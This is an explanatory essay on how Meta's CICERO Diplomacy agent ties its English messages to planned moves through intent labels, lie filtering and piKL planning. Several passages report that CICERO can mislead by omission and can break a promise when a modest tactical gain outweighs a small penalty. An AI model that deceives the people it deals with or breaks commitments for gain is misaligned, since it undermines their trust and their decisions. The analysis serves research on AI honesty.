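# Matching words to moves: intent-conditioned dialogue in CICERO and language-model Diplomacy players

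## What do Diplomacy players promise each other, and why can words and moves differ?

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set in Europe before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and then reveal them all at once. The rules don't require them to move as they said they would. In 2022 a research team at Meta presented CICERO, an AI agent that plays the full game with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe it as the first agent to reach human-level performance in the game. Such an agent has to both choose moves and write messages about them, and it makes a poor ally if its moves don't match its messages.

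### The rules, and why players need one another

The board divides Europe into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player runs one of seven Great Powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) and may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each supply centre they control. A player who reaches 18 centres wins outright. Otherwise the survivors share a draw, or the game stops at an agreed date and the player with the most centres wins.

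Each year of play has a spring turn and a fall turn. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players begin each turn with fifteen minutes to talk (thirty on the first turn), usually in private groups of two or three. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit: hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. A player's action is the full set of orders they submit for the turn. Only the draw for countries at the start involves chance, so players are mostly uncertain about what the other six will do.

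All units are equally strong, and a province holds only one. If one unit attacks another without support, the result is a standoff and both stay where they are. To dislodge the other unit, the attacker needs a support order from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. That second unit may belong to another player, and much of the negotiation in Diplomacy is about getting this support.

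In an example adapted from *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the sea between Denmark and Norway, and wants to take Sweden, where a Russian fleet is holding. England has a fleet in Norway. If Germany attacks alone, it is one against one and the attack fails. If England orders its fleet to support the attack, it is two against one, so the Russian fleet has to retreat and Germany takes Sweden. England therefore writes to Germany, "I will support you there."

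Germany may waste a turn on an attack that cannot work. England may waste its fleet's turn too, because a support order has to match the move it supports. If the German fleet goes to Denmark instead, the English order fails. A third player can also spoil the plan. If a Russian army in St Petersburg attacks Norway, it cuts the English support even if the attack fails. England has then kept its word, but Germany still fails to take Sweden. A test of England's promise therefore has to check the orders England wrote rather than the result on the board.

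### What players say, and what it binds them to

In Diplomacy, words and moves can differ because players may say anything, and neither talk nor a written agreement binds them. Game theorists call this cheap talk, and *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to Diplomacy. The rulebook uses a lie to teach the rules on blocked moves. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to hold. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. The Russian army blocks the German army, which blocks the fleet.

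Players talk about more than the orders they promise to give. In the supplement to the CICERO paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) also list truces, promises not to take some action, promises about later turns or of general goodwill, and gossip about other players' plans. Much of this is hard to check against a player's orders. An alliance, for instance, can deteriorate without either side breaking a particular promise.

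Even promises about moves tend to be vague. Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 utterances from human games with the moves they implied. About half (4,412) implied no move, and only 598 described one completely. The remaining 3,868 left something out, such as the unit, the place or the country, and 562 of these were agreements that did not say what the player was agreeing to. England's message is typical. It does not name the fleet, and a reader needs the previous sentence and the map to tell that "there" means Sweden. Counting broken promises therefore requires first interpreting what was promised, and that interpretation can be wrong.

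### Four things to keep apart

When England writes to Germany, it has some plan for the fleet in Norway, which the message may or may not reflect. England may then change that plan after further talks, perhaps with Russia or France. Its orders may not match even the latest plan, because a player can write the wrong order by mistake and the rules enforce any legal order.

A *mismatch when speaking* occurs when a message contradicts the player's plan at the time of writing. A *mismatch when moving* occurs when the submitted orders differ from what an earlier message announced. Either can happen without the other. In every row of the table below, England has sent Germany the same promise of support.

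| England's plan when writing | Plan after further talks | Order submitted | Mismatch when speaking | Mismatch when moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Germany | Support Germany | Support | No | No |
| Support Germany | Hold in Norway | Hold | No | Yes |
| Hold in Norway | Hold in Norway | Hold | Yes | Yes |
| Hold in Norway | Support Germany | Support | Yes | No |
| Support Germany | Support Germany | Hold, by a slip | No | Yes |

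Germany sees only the message and the orders, so it can't tell the change of mind, the lie and the slip apart. In all three, England promised support and the support did not come. In the fourth row, England lied but then decided to keep its promise, and Germany will probably never find out about the lie.

Wongkamjan and colleagues define a broken commitment as one where a player says it will give an order, or agrees to give it, but doesn't include it in its final set. The definition deliberately includes players who change plans without telling anyone. In one of their examples, Germany agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark instead to defend against France, leaving England to act on the old agreement. Whether or not this counts as deception, the harm to England is the same, and a second message from Germany could have prevented it.

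Detecting a mismatch when a message is sent is harder, because it requires knowing the speaker's plan at that moment. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked their human players to enter their intended moves before each round of talks. This helps, but players may change their plans during the talks. CICERO is easier to study because the plan behind each of its messages is an explicit list of orders that the software can log.

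### Why copying human players does not close the gap

The obvious way to build an agent that talks like a Diplomacy player is to train a language model on players' messages. The Meta team obtained 40,408 games with dialogue from webDiplomacy.net, containing about 12.9 million messages. A model that learns to predict the next message in such games will produce plausible Diplomacy dialogue, but this training does not specifically teach it to write messages that fit the moves it is about to make.

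Suppose England promises support into Sweden in a hundred games in the data. In some, England is lying. In others, it means the promise, but then Russia makes a better offer. A model that accurately imitates all hundred games learns that players in England's position make this promise and that they sometimes keep it and sometimes don't, so it reproduces their inconsistency.

CICERO's training relies on inferred labels to link messages to moves. Bakhtin and colleagues considered labeling each message with the orders its sender went on to submit, so that the model would learn which words go with which moves. But those orders misdescribe the message if the sender was dishonest or if later messages changed the sender's plans. "I will support you" would then be labeled "hold" in a fair number of cases, and the model would learn to rely less on the label.

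Human players also mention things that aren't on the board, such as their personal lives, earlier games and trouble with the website. The model is trained on these messages without access to the facts behind them, and Brown and colleagues report that CICERO's dialogue model was prone to making up such details. A model imitating human players could easily write a message as England that blames the missing support on its internet connection.

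Training without human data has problems too. Agents that learn only by playing against copies of themselves can develop a private language. Bakhtin and colleagues note that such agents did well at their task in earlier work, but people could not interpret their words. Even in Diplomacy without talk, the team's own self-taught agent played badly with several humans because it had not learned the habits that human allies expect.

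### Negotiating agents before CICERO

For a long time, Diplomacy programs avoided the problem by not using sentences. Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann worked on a negotiating agent in a setting where promises could be broken. By making a suggestion, the sender both asked its partner for certain actions and promised its own. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) reported that their line of work had led to a player, Diplomat, that consistently beat humans. This is hard to reconcile with Kramár and colleagues' judgment that the hand-built agents of the period were far weaker than human players, unless the human opponents differed considerably in strength. Later programs shared a common message code, which DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) arranges in levels, from no communication, through peace and alliances, to proposals for specific orders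 and arrangements with several parts.

In a code of this sort, a promise is easy to check. Tan (2019), in *Agent Madoff*, describes a program for a 2017 competition whose software wrote an "order commitment" as a year, a season and an order. England's promise would be something like (1902, Spring, fleet Norway supports fleet Skagerrak to Sweden). The competition also ruled out broken promises, because the module that chose the moves always obeyed the deals. Kramár and colleagues, whose paper came out in the same month as CICERO's, treated an agreement as a restriction on the actions open to each side. With binding agreements, their negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate, which is a fair measure of how much reliable promises help in this game. They then dropped the assumption that agreements bind, so agents could break them.

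Early agents learned to negotiate in English on games simpler than Diplomacy. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 human dialogues in which two people divide some books, hats and balls, each without knowing what the items are worth to the other. A network trained to imitate these dialogues wrote fluently but compromised too readily, averaging 4.7 points against people who averaged 5.8. Training the network to win points helped against other programs, but the same parameters controlled both its bargaining and its English, so training to improve one could damage the other.

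The remedy was to decide what to say before deciding how to say it. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, had their model first pick one of 50 learned codes, which served as short-term plans, and then write a sentence to fit. The codes had to predict how the conversation would continue and what deal the two sides would reach if it stopped there. The new model averaged 6.75 points when playing against the older word-by-word model, while a copy of the older model averaged 5.33. Further training could now adjust the choice of plan without changing the model's English. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, made the plan readable. Their agent haggled over second-hand goods from Craigslist. One component chose a move such as propose(price=150), and another found a suitable human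 sentence and filled in the price.

But neither of these games gives players much room to break a promise. Two players who enter conflicting divisions of the hats and balls both score zero, and a Craigslist sale closes when one side formally accepts the other's offer. In Diplomacy, England can agree to everything and still order its fleet to hold. CICERO also separated the plan from the wording, and it represented the plan as game orders, with one set for the sender and another for the recipient.

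## How does CICERO learn to write a message that fits a given plan?

CICERO's dialogue model receives a plan together with the conversation so far, and writes a message to fit both. To train it, the Meta team needed millions of human messages, each paired with the plan behind it. But webDiplomacy.net had stored only the messages and the submitted orders, not what players were planning as they wrote. So the team trained a second model, the intent model, to infer a plan from each message. How well CICERO's messages fit its plans depends largely on how accurate those inferred plans are.

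### What an intent contains

Bakhtin and colleagues call the plan behind a message its intent, z. They define it as the set of actions that the sender and recipient will most likely take if no further dialogue follows. The set covers the current turn through the next turn on which units move. For England's promise of support into Sweden, the intent would contain an order for every English and German unit, including the support order for England's fleet in Norway and Germany's move from the Skagerrak to Sweden.

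The plan includes the recipient's orders because so many Diplomacy messages are requests. In an example from *CICERO* (2022), Meta's announcement of the agent, CICERO plays France and its plan has England supporting its move into Burgundy. Given that plan, the dialogue model might ask England for the support.

This definition concerns what a message makes likely, so it only approximates the sender's communicative intent, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. For an honest message, the difference hardly matters. But if England promises support while planning to hold, CICERO's training label is support, because that is what anyone with only the conversation to go on would predict.

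Using orders as the format for plans had two practical advantages. CICERO's planner already works in orders, so it can pick moves that are worth proposing to both sides. The planner also handles which moves are legal or sensible, so the dialogue model has much less to learn about that. The team considered richer intents that would single out a few of the orders, cover a third player's moves or set a tone. These would have been harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model inputs unlike its training data. Because the team stuck to orders, the planner cannot make the dialogue model ask a particular question, explain a move or reveal a particular fact.

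### Training on plans and messages

The dialogue model started as R2C2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained to restore corrupted passages of internet text. The team then trained it on the webDiplomacy messages, except for 20,563 held back to check its predictions.

The model learns the distribution p(y | x, z), the probability of a message given a situation and an intent:

- y is the message that a human player sent.
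- x is the situation, written out as text. It contains the sender's conversations with all six other players, the orders from earlier turns, the current units and supply centres, any draw votes, the game's settings, the sender's rating, and the time since the last message.
- z is the intent of the message y.

(Brown and colleagues print the distribution as p(x | y, z) at one point, but this must be a slip, since x is the input.) Training minimises the usual loss for language models, with the intent as an extra input:

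L(θ) = −Σₖ log p_θ(yₖ | x, z, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here yₖ is the k-th token of the message, a word or part of a word, and θ is the model's parameters. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that the human player wrote next. It does not reward honesty or winning. If the trained model writes messages that match its plan, it is because the training messages matched the plans attached to them.

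The player's rating is a simpler example of the same method. The team sorted players into five bands by rating and, during training, gave the model the band of each message's author. In play, CICERO always sets the band to 5, so the model writes like a player in the top fifth. The intent likewise describes an existing message during training, but in play the planner sets it before the message is written. The team had to infer the intents, whereas ratings follow from game results.

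Brown and colleagues give a made-up training example in which the intent leaves much of the message open. In the fall of 1902, Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea and adds that it can't have Italy in the Aegean. The intent contains nine orders for the current turn, five Austrian and four Turkish, as well as orders for the following spring. The message mentions only two of the nine current orders, the Turkish fleet's move from the Aegean to the Ionian and the support from the Austrian fleet in Greece. It omits, for example, a Turkish order to support Austria into Rumania. The remark about Italy matches no order. The dialogue model therefore still selects which parts of the plan to mention and what reasons to offer, which it learned to do by imitating people.

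The dialogue model's input is also limited to 2,048 tokens. Emily Dinan, a member of the CICERO team, estimated in a Reddit Q&A that this typically covers only a few turns of dialogue. CICERO may therefore write to an ally with no record of what it promised that ally earlier in the game.

### Labeling the messages

Players lie and change their plans, so the orders they submit are unreliable labels for their messages. In a hypothetical dataset, England promises Germany support into Sweden in 100 messages and tells Germany that its fleet will hold in another 50. England keeps 70 of the promises but holds in the other 30 cases, and it holds all 50 times it said it would. If the submitted orders served as labels, 80 messages would be labeled "hold", and 30 of those would be promises of support. A dialogue model trained on these labels would promise support three times in eight when its plan was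 to hold, an error that labels based on what England wrote would avoid.

The team therefore wanted an intent model that predicts orders as if players mean what they write. They trained BART-large, a smaller language model, first on Diplomacy dialogue and then to predict, from the board and the conversation, which orders a player submitted at the end of the turn. A model trained on this task with all the games would learn to discount promises. That would help it predict what an opponent will do, but make it worse at labeling a message with its content.

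To reduce this effect, the team removed the turns on which someone had probably lied. Nobody had marked the lies, so the team looked for turns that were likely to provoke a complaint. They drew up a set M of accusations, including "you lied to me last turn". For each turn t, they took the conversation D_t and the state of the game at the start of the next turn, s_{t+1}. A dialogue model that had trained without intents then gave the probability that player i would send an accusation m to player j. The "lie score" of the turn is

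L(s_t, D_t) = max_{i,j} Σ_{m∈M} P_{i→j}(m | s_{t+1}, D_t)

To score a turn, the team added up the probabilities of all the accusations for each pair of players and kept the highest total. If England promised to support Germany's attack on Sweden and then held, the attack has failed by the start of the next turn, and an accusation from Germany to England becomes more probable. The team dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, which they call the "truthful" subset.

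The score measures how likely a turn is to draw a complaint. A change of mind or a badly written order can strand Germany just as a lie can, and would probably score about as high. This matters little, since the team had reason to drop any turn where words and orders differed. Lies that harm nobody are more of a problem, because they provoke no complaint and stay in the data. The 5% is a cutoff, not an estimate of how often people lie on webDiplomacy.

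Next, the team applied the intent model to the messages. To infer England's orders from its promise to Germany, they gave the model England's conversations with all the other players up to and including the promise, so a later offer from Russia could not affect the prediction. They then added two made-up messages, one from England to Germany and one from Germany to England, both reading "I've entered those orders." These signal that the two players have agreed, so the model is most likely to predict the orders they were discussing. For Germany's orders, the team limited the input to the conversation between England and Germany, as if Germany were coordinating with no one else.

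To test the labels, team members read 194 messages and wrote down the orders each one mentioned. For example, they recorded "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" as an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. They then counted how often the intent model's prediction contained those orders. The rate was 77% for the simplest version of the model. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised it to 87%, and adding the inserted messages raised it to 93%. Using the lie score to restrict training to the truthful subset raised it to 97%, a gain of about eight messages.

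A score of 97% is good, but it covers only the orders that a message mentions. In the Turkish example, that would be two orders out of nine, and the other seven are the model's best guess. By Wongkamjan and colleagues' count, about half of human messages imply no move, so the entire label for those is a guess. Software inferred the intents in CICERO's data, and people wrote them only for this small test, although Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* describes the data as diligently labeled by humans.

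### One exchange, from label to play

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the method with a short exchange. England has a fleet in the North Sea, and France has a unit in Belgium. England asks whether France wants the fleet to support Belgium. France replies that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move.

To label England's opening question, the intent model receives the conversation up to that question, followed by the inserted messages of agreement. It predicts that the English fleet will support Belgium and that the French unit there will hold. This label is right for the question, which was about defending Belgium, even though both players have switched to a different plan by the end of the exchange. If the team had used the final orders, the label would have been an attack on Holland that France had not yet mentioned.

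Holland has already been mentioned when England writes "Alright, I'll support you in". The label for this message contains two orders, one for the North Sea fleet to support the move from Belgium to Holland and one for the French unit to make that move. During training, the dialogue model receives the board, the conversation up to France's reply and this label, and its parameters are adjusted to make England's answer more probable. Over millions of examples, it learns how people put such orders into words.

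During play, CICERO's planner, rather than the intent model, supplies the orders. In one example, CICERO, playing England, suggests a "bounce" in the English Channel, meaning that both players try to move in and so keep each other out. France declines because it needs its fleet in the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. The planner now has England moving from London to the North Sea and France moving from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic. With these orders as its intent, the dialogue model writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

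The model draws each word at random from the most probable candidates, those that together make up 90% of the probability. The same plan can therefore produce different messages, and occasionally one that doesn't fit it. Style also depends on the conversation so far, but at the start of a game there isn't one. For the first message, the team inserted two messages by Diplomacy experts into the history, as if CICERO had already sent them to other players. The intent still determined which moves the message was about. In a blind comparison, participants preferred the messages written with this help in 73% of 121 pairs.

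### What happened to the lies

Meta trained CICERO's dialogue model, which writes every message CICERO sends, on lies as well as truthful messages. Brown and colleagues state that the intent model labeled every message in the training data, and that the dialogue model trained on all the messages outside the validation set. That comes to about 12.88 million messages. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Deception* that Meta trained CICERO on a truthful subset of the data, which is true of the intent model but not of the dialogue model.

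The team changed the plan attached to each lie. Suppose a human player, as England, wrote "I will support you" with no intention of doing so. The intent model would normally infer a plan to support, so the dialogue model would receive a promise of support paired with a plan to support. An honest England would have produced the same pair, so the liar's message is just as good an example of how to express that plan.

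Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, told Vice that CICERO's language model had to get past "the density of human lying" in its training data. For the dialogue model, the team dealt with this by relabeling the data. They deleted suspect turns only when training the model that produced the labels. Noam Brown made a stronger claim in the Reddit session, where he wrote as MetaAI_Official that the dialogue model is trained to write messages that "honestly correspond to the intents". This describes the aim fairly, but the method has some gaps.

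One gap arises because the intent model inferred England's orders from England's conversations with everyone, not just with Germany. If England had already told France that its promise to support Germany was a trick, the model might well have predicted that England would hold. The dialogue model would then have received a promise of support paired with a plan to hold, which is an example of how to lie. Brown and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If the 3% error rate from the small test held for the whole dataset, nearly 400,000 messages would have the wrong label, though many of those errors would be unrelated to lying.

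Another gap is that an intent covers only the orders of the two players in the conversation. England might tell Germany, falsely, that France is about to attack. The intent contains no orders for France, so relabeling can't correct the claim. The dialogue model learned to make such claims the way people do, whether or not they were true.

Relabeling also left the dialogue model with little guidance on how to talk to a player CICERO is about to attack, because people seldom announce an attack to its target, and when they lie about it, their messages are labeled with peaceful intents. In play, CICERO gives the dialogue model the action it plans to take, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that hostile plans sometimes produced intents unlike those in the training data. They also saw a risk that CICERO would tell a player which of that player's territories it planned to attack. Goff told Vice that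 the more truthful CICERO became, the more likely it was to reveal an attack to its target. Some of CICERO's message filters exist to limit such leaks.

### Do the messages fit the plan?

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a critical essay on the project, questions whether CICERO's language is grounded in its intents. For instance, when CICERO promises to keep its armies out of Galicia, it may only be repeating a phrase that winning players have often used in similar positions. If so, its messages should stay much the same when it is given a different plan for the same board.

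Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO plays England in the same position with three different plans. When the plan is to convoy an army to Belgium with French and German help, CICERO asks both players for support. When the plan is to help France into Belgium, it offers France that support. When the plan is to convoy an army to Norway and send a fleet to the Barents Sea against Russia, it tells Germany about both moves. The plan clearly affects the messages in this example, though the team selected it.

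CICERO asks Russia whether it would mind an English army in Norway, and it uses the same words whether the plan is to help France or includes the hostile move to the Barents Sea. The question doesn't contradict the hostile plan, since the army really is going to Norway, but it leaves out the fleet's move to the Barents Sea. A message can therefore be consistent with CICERO's plan and still mislead the recipient about it.

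The team compared three versions of the dialogue model. One had only the conversation as input, another also had the board and the other game information, and the full version had the intents as well. Each wrote messages for 126 situations from human games. Two expert Diplomacy players then judged whether each message fit the state of the game, whether it fit the agent's plan, and whether it was notably good by the standards of an average human player.

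| Input to the dialogue model | Consistent with game state | Consistent with plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and intents | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% | 7.70 |

A model with no access to the plan was consistent with it 76% of the time, but a greeting or a vague expression of goodwill is consistent with almost any plan, so the failures are more informative. Out of 126 messages, 30 failed the test when the model had only the conversation, 21 when it also had the game state, and 9 when it had the intents too. By a rough calculation that treats the three sets of messages as independent samples, the drop from 30 to 21 could easily be chance, but the drop from 21 to 9 probably isn't.

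Both raters were members of the research team. They knew that models had written the messages but not which model had written each one, which should have limited any bias in favour of the full version. They had also picked the situations for "interestingness". Such positions may offer more chances to contradict a plan than ordinary ones, so the 7% failure rate might not hold across a whole game. The rate was also measured on unfiltered messages, while CICERO's opponents received only those that passed the filters. I put more weight on the difference between the versions than on any single percentage.

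Perplexity measures how well a model predicts messages that people wrote. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Adding the intents lowered perplexity by 0.24, three times as much as adding the game state did. But the intent model had inferred each intent from the same message that the dialogue model then had to predict, so the intents should help. The drop shows that the intents carry information about the messages and that the dialogue model uses it. The expert ratings are better evidence that the dialogue model's messages fit a plan.

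None of this establishes that intents help CICERO win. Brown and colleagues ran simulated games in which one agent played against six copies of an agent that imitates people. CICERO averaged 32.0% of the score, and a version without intents averaged 35.5%. The comparison is poor because the version without intents also lacked filters and so sent more messages. The imitation agents responded to how many friendly messages they received, and the messages' content made no visible difference. Against six copies of CICERO, the version without intents scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal one-seventh share.

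Games against people would have been a better test, but the team didn't run any with a dialogue model that lacked intents. Dinan explained on Reddit that such an agent would probably frustrate the other players, who would then be unlikely to cooperate and would quickly identify it as an AI. The concern is reasonable, but it means the team didn't measure the value of intents in games against people.

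Outside researchers who later studied CICERO's play were much less impressed by its messages. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), one of them, May, says of CICERO's messages over a game, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." May was comparing what CICERO said over a game with what it did, while the raters who produced the 93% consistency rate were looking for mismatches at the time CICERO spoke.

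## How does CICERO choose the plan it speaks from, and when does that plan change?

CICERO first predicts what the other six players will do, based on what they have said and what would benefit them. It then picks the orders that score best against those predictions, minus a small penalty for orders that a person in its position would be unlikely to give after the same conversations. It keeps planning until the turn ends, so a message can fit its plan when sent and still turn out false.

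### A first guess from the board and the conversation

The prediction starts from a dialogue-conditional action model, which uses the board and the conversation so far to estimate the probability of each action a player might submit. These probabilities form a policy, which the Meta team calls the anchor policy, τ, because the later steps start from it and penalise departures from it.

This model is similar to the intent model. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe training it on the webDiplomacy games to predict all seven players' orders from only the conversations one of them could see. They removed suspected lies from the intent model's training data but don't mention doing so for this model, so it presumably learned to discount promises.

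A player with several units has too many possible actions to compare, so CICERO shortlists 35 for each player. It samples 30 from the anchor policy and 30 from a second policy, trained through self-play, that does not use the dialogue. It then keeps the 35 to which the anchor policy gives the highest probability. For itself and the player it is writing to, CICERO also adds an action that people would typically discuss at that point in the conversation. Adam Lerer, a CICERO team member, wrote on Reddit as MetaAI_Official that CICERO will also evaluate an unexpected move if another player suggests it.

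On its own, the anchor policy is easy to manipulate. In one test position, it gave a probability of about 94% that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model gave Belgium a probability of 85%. Brown and colleagues suggest that people tend to write such messages only after a real agreement, so the model treats the thanks as evidence of one. If CICERO played the most likely action under its anchor policy, opponents could use false messages like this to control its moves.

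### How piKL corrects the guess

CICERO corrects the anchor policy with piKL, an algorithm that Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced for games without dialogue. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Player i's policy πᵢ maximises

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

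Here uᵢ is the player's expected score when the others follow the policies π₋ᵢ. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when πᵢ equals the anchor policy and grows as πᵢ diverges from it. λ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

The algorithm works in rounds. In each one, it estimates the average score Q(a) that each action would have earned against the other players' policies so far. It then reweights the anchor policy,

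π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

and averages the result into its running prediction. If one action is worth λ more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Suppose that after Russia's message, the anchor policy gives Belgium a probability of 85% and Norway 15%, and Norway is worth 0.05 more to England in expected score. The probability of Norway rises only to 23% with λ = 0.1, but it rises to 96% with λ = 0.01, so Russia's trick has almost no effect at the lower value.

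The evidence that people play roughly as piKL assumes comes from Diplomacy without dialogue, where Jacob and colleagues found that piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better. Those experiments could not show whether piKL is equally good at predicting how people act on promises.

People differ in how closely they stick to the expected move, so CICERO draws λ at random in each round from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, which it scales up in positions where the outcome is more uncertain. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed this version in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They suggest reading each λ as a type of player: the higher the λ, the more the player does what people normally do instead of taking whatever scores best. Their agent Diplodocus used the method in a 200-game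 tournament with 62 people, and its two versions had the best average scores among players with more than two games.

The mixture of types lets CICERO allow roughly for lies, though it has no separate step that judges whether a message is honest. If Germany promises to leave Denmark alone but would gain a lot by attacking it, the low-λ types attack, so CICERO's prediction for Germany includes some chance of an attack.

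### From six conversations to one prediction

CICERO runs this calculation separately with each of the other six players because conversations between players are private. If CICERO is Italy and tells Austria that it will move to Venice, France has not seen the message and shouldn't be able to react to it. A single calculation for all seven players would let France's predicted policy depend on that message.

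Each calculation takes 256 rounds. In each round, CICERO samples an action for itself and one for the other player, and draws likely orders for the remaining five from the dialogue-free policy. It then advances the game by a turn and estimates the final scores with a value network. The team trained this network through self-play, with a penalty that kept play human-like.

CICERO still has to combine the six predictions, because treating them as independent would miss coordination between players. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Germany may have privately agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. CICERO doesn't know which, but it should expect France to move to whichever province Germany supports.

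CICERO therefore samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and weights each one by

w(a) = π_RL(a) / ∏ⱼ π_RL(aⱼ)

where π_RL is the dialogue-free policy. The numerator is the probability of the whole combination, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the players acted independently. Suppose France and Germany each choose the Ruhr or Munich half the time, but π_RL has them choosing the same province 90% of the time. Each matching pair then has a probability of 0.45 rather than 0.25 and gets a weight of 1.8, while each mismatched pair gets a weight of 0.2. The combined prediction now has the two players agreeing in nine cases out of ten.

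### What it costs CICERO to depart from the conversation

CICERO then chooses its own action, the one that maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Here u(a) is the action's expected score against the combined prediction, and τ(a) is its probability under CICERO's own anchor policy, which depends on the dialogue. Suppose the action that matches the dialogue has τ = 0.6 and a rival action has τ = 0.01. The rival wins if it adds more than

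0.003 × log(0.6/0.01) ≈ 0.012

to CICERO's expected score. A full win scores 1 and the average player scores 0.143, so this is about 9% of an average score. The price rises slowly as the rival becomes less likely:

| τ of the rival action | Extra expected score it needs | Share of an average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 8.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 13% |

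In CICERO's games, a player's score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. If six players had five centres each and the seventh had four, a player with five who took one from another player would raise their score from 0.15 to 0.21. The penalty of 0.012 is about a fifth of that gain, so a fairly modest tactical advantage is enough to make CICERO depart from what it said.

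The team deliberately chose a small λ for CICERO's own moves. Most of the λ values it uses to predict other players are higher, so it predicts that they will stay closer to what the conversation implies than it does itself. Brown and colleagues explain in the main paper that this leaves CICERO more room to deviate when the most human-like action is a poor one. For the first turn, the team multiplied the λ values by ten. If that included the λ for CICERO's own moves, as their account suggests, the penalty in the example would be about 0.12.

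The penalty depends on how likely a human player would be to give those orders in that position after those conversations, not on whether the orders break a promise. If people who promise support often fail to give it when a better move is available, the anchor policy will reflect this. The penalty for breaking a promise is therefore smallest in the situations where people most often break such promises. Suppose England has promised Germany support, and the anchor policy gives a probability of 0.6 to supporting Germany and 0.3 to breaking the promise. Breaking it then carries a penalty of only 0.002.

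When actions score equally, CICERO chooses between them using the anchor policy. Noam Brown, writing on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, gave the example of a game CICERO is certain to lose whatever it does. It then plays in a human-like way, which may include retaliating against whoever attacked it.

### Turning the choice into something to say

The planner outputs a range of actions with probabilities for each of the other players, but only one action for CICERO. Brown and colleagues say this is to avoid inconsistency between dialogue and behavior. If the plan were 60% support for Germany and 40% a move to the North Sea, CICERO would have to pick one each time it wrote a message and again when it submitted its orders, so it could tell Germany one thing and France another. With a single action, every message is based on the same orders until the plan changes.

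The intent also needs an action for the recipient. CICERO considers only actions that are reasonably likely under both piKL's prediction for that player and an imitation intent model, which predicts the actions that a person's next message would be about. An action qualifies if it has at least a tenth of the top action's probability under each. CICERO then picks the qualifying action with the highest expected score for itself, assuming it carries out its own planned action.

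Suppose CICERO is England, writing to Germany, and its own plan includes support into Sweden and a move to Belgium. In this invented example, the top action has a probability of 50% under piKL and 40% under the intent model, so the cutoffs are 5% and 4%:

| Germany's action | piKL | Intent model | CICERO's expected score | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Sweden | 50% | 40% | 0.150 | Yes |
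| Attack Sweden and support England into Belgium | 10% | 8% | 0.175 | Yes |
| Send every unit against France | 1% | 6% | 0.190 | No |
| Attack England | 20% | 1% | 0.120 | No |

CICERO picks the second action and might ask Germany for support into Belgium. It thinks Germany is five times as likely to make a simple attack on Sweden, and twice as likely to attack England, but neither move goes into the intent. Germany's half of the intent is therefore a proposal rather than CICERO's best guess at what Germany will do. The first requirement rules out requests that Germany would almost certainly refuse, and the second keeps intents similar to those the dialogue model saw in training. If no action meets both, CICERO uses the intent model's top choice.

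The imitation intent model, rather than the planner, fills in both players' orders for the following turn, given their orders for the current turn. The team did this to save time, and because the board a turn later is too uncertain for careful planning to help much. As a result, when CICERO tells Germany what it will do next season, the message is based on a guess at what people would discuss, and CICERO has not checked whether its planner would choose those orders.

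### How a sincere message becomes false

Brown and colleagues report that CICERO recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message. When the turn ends, it submits its latest orders.

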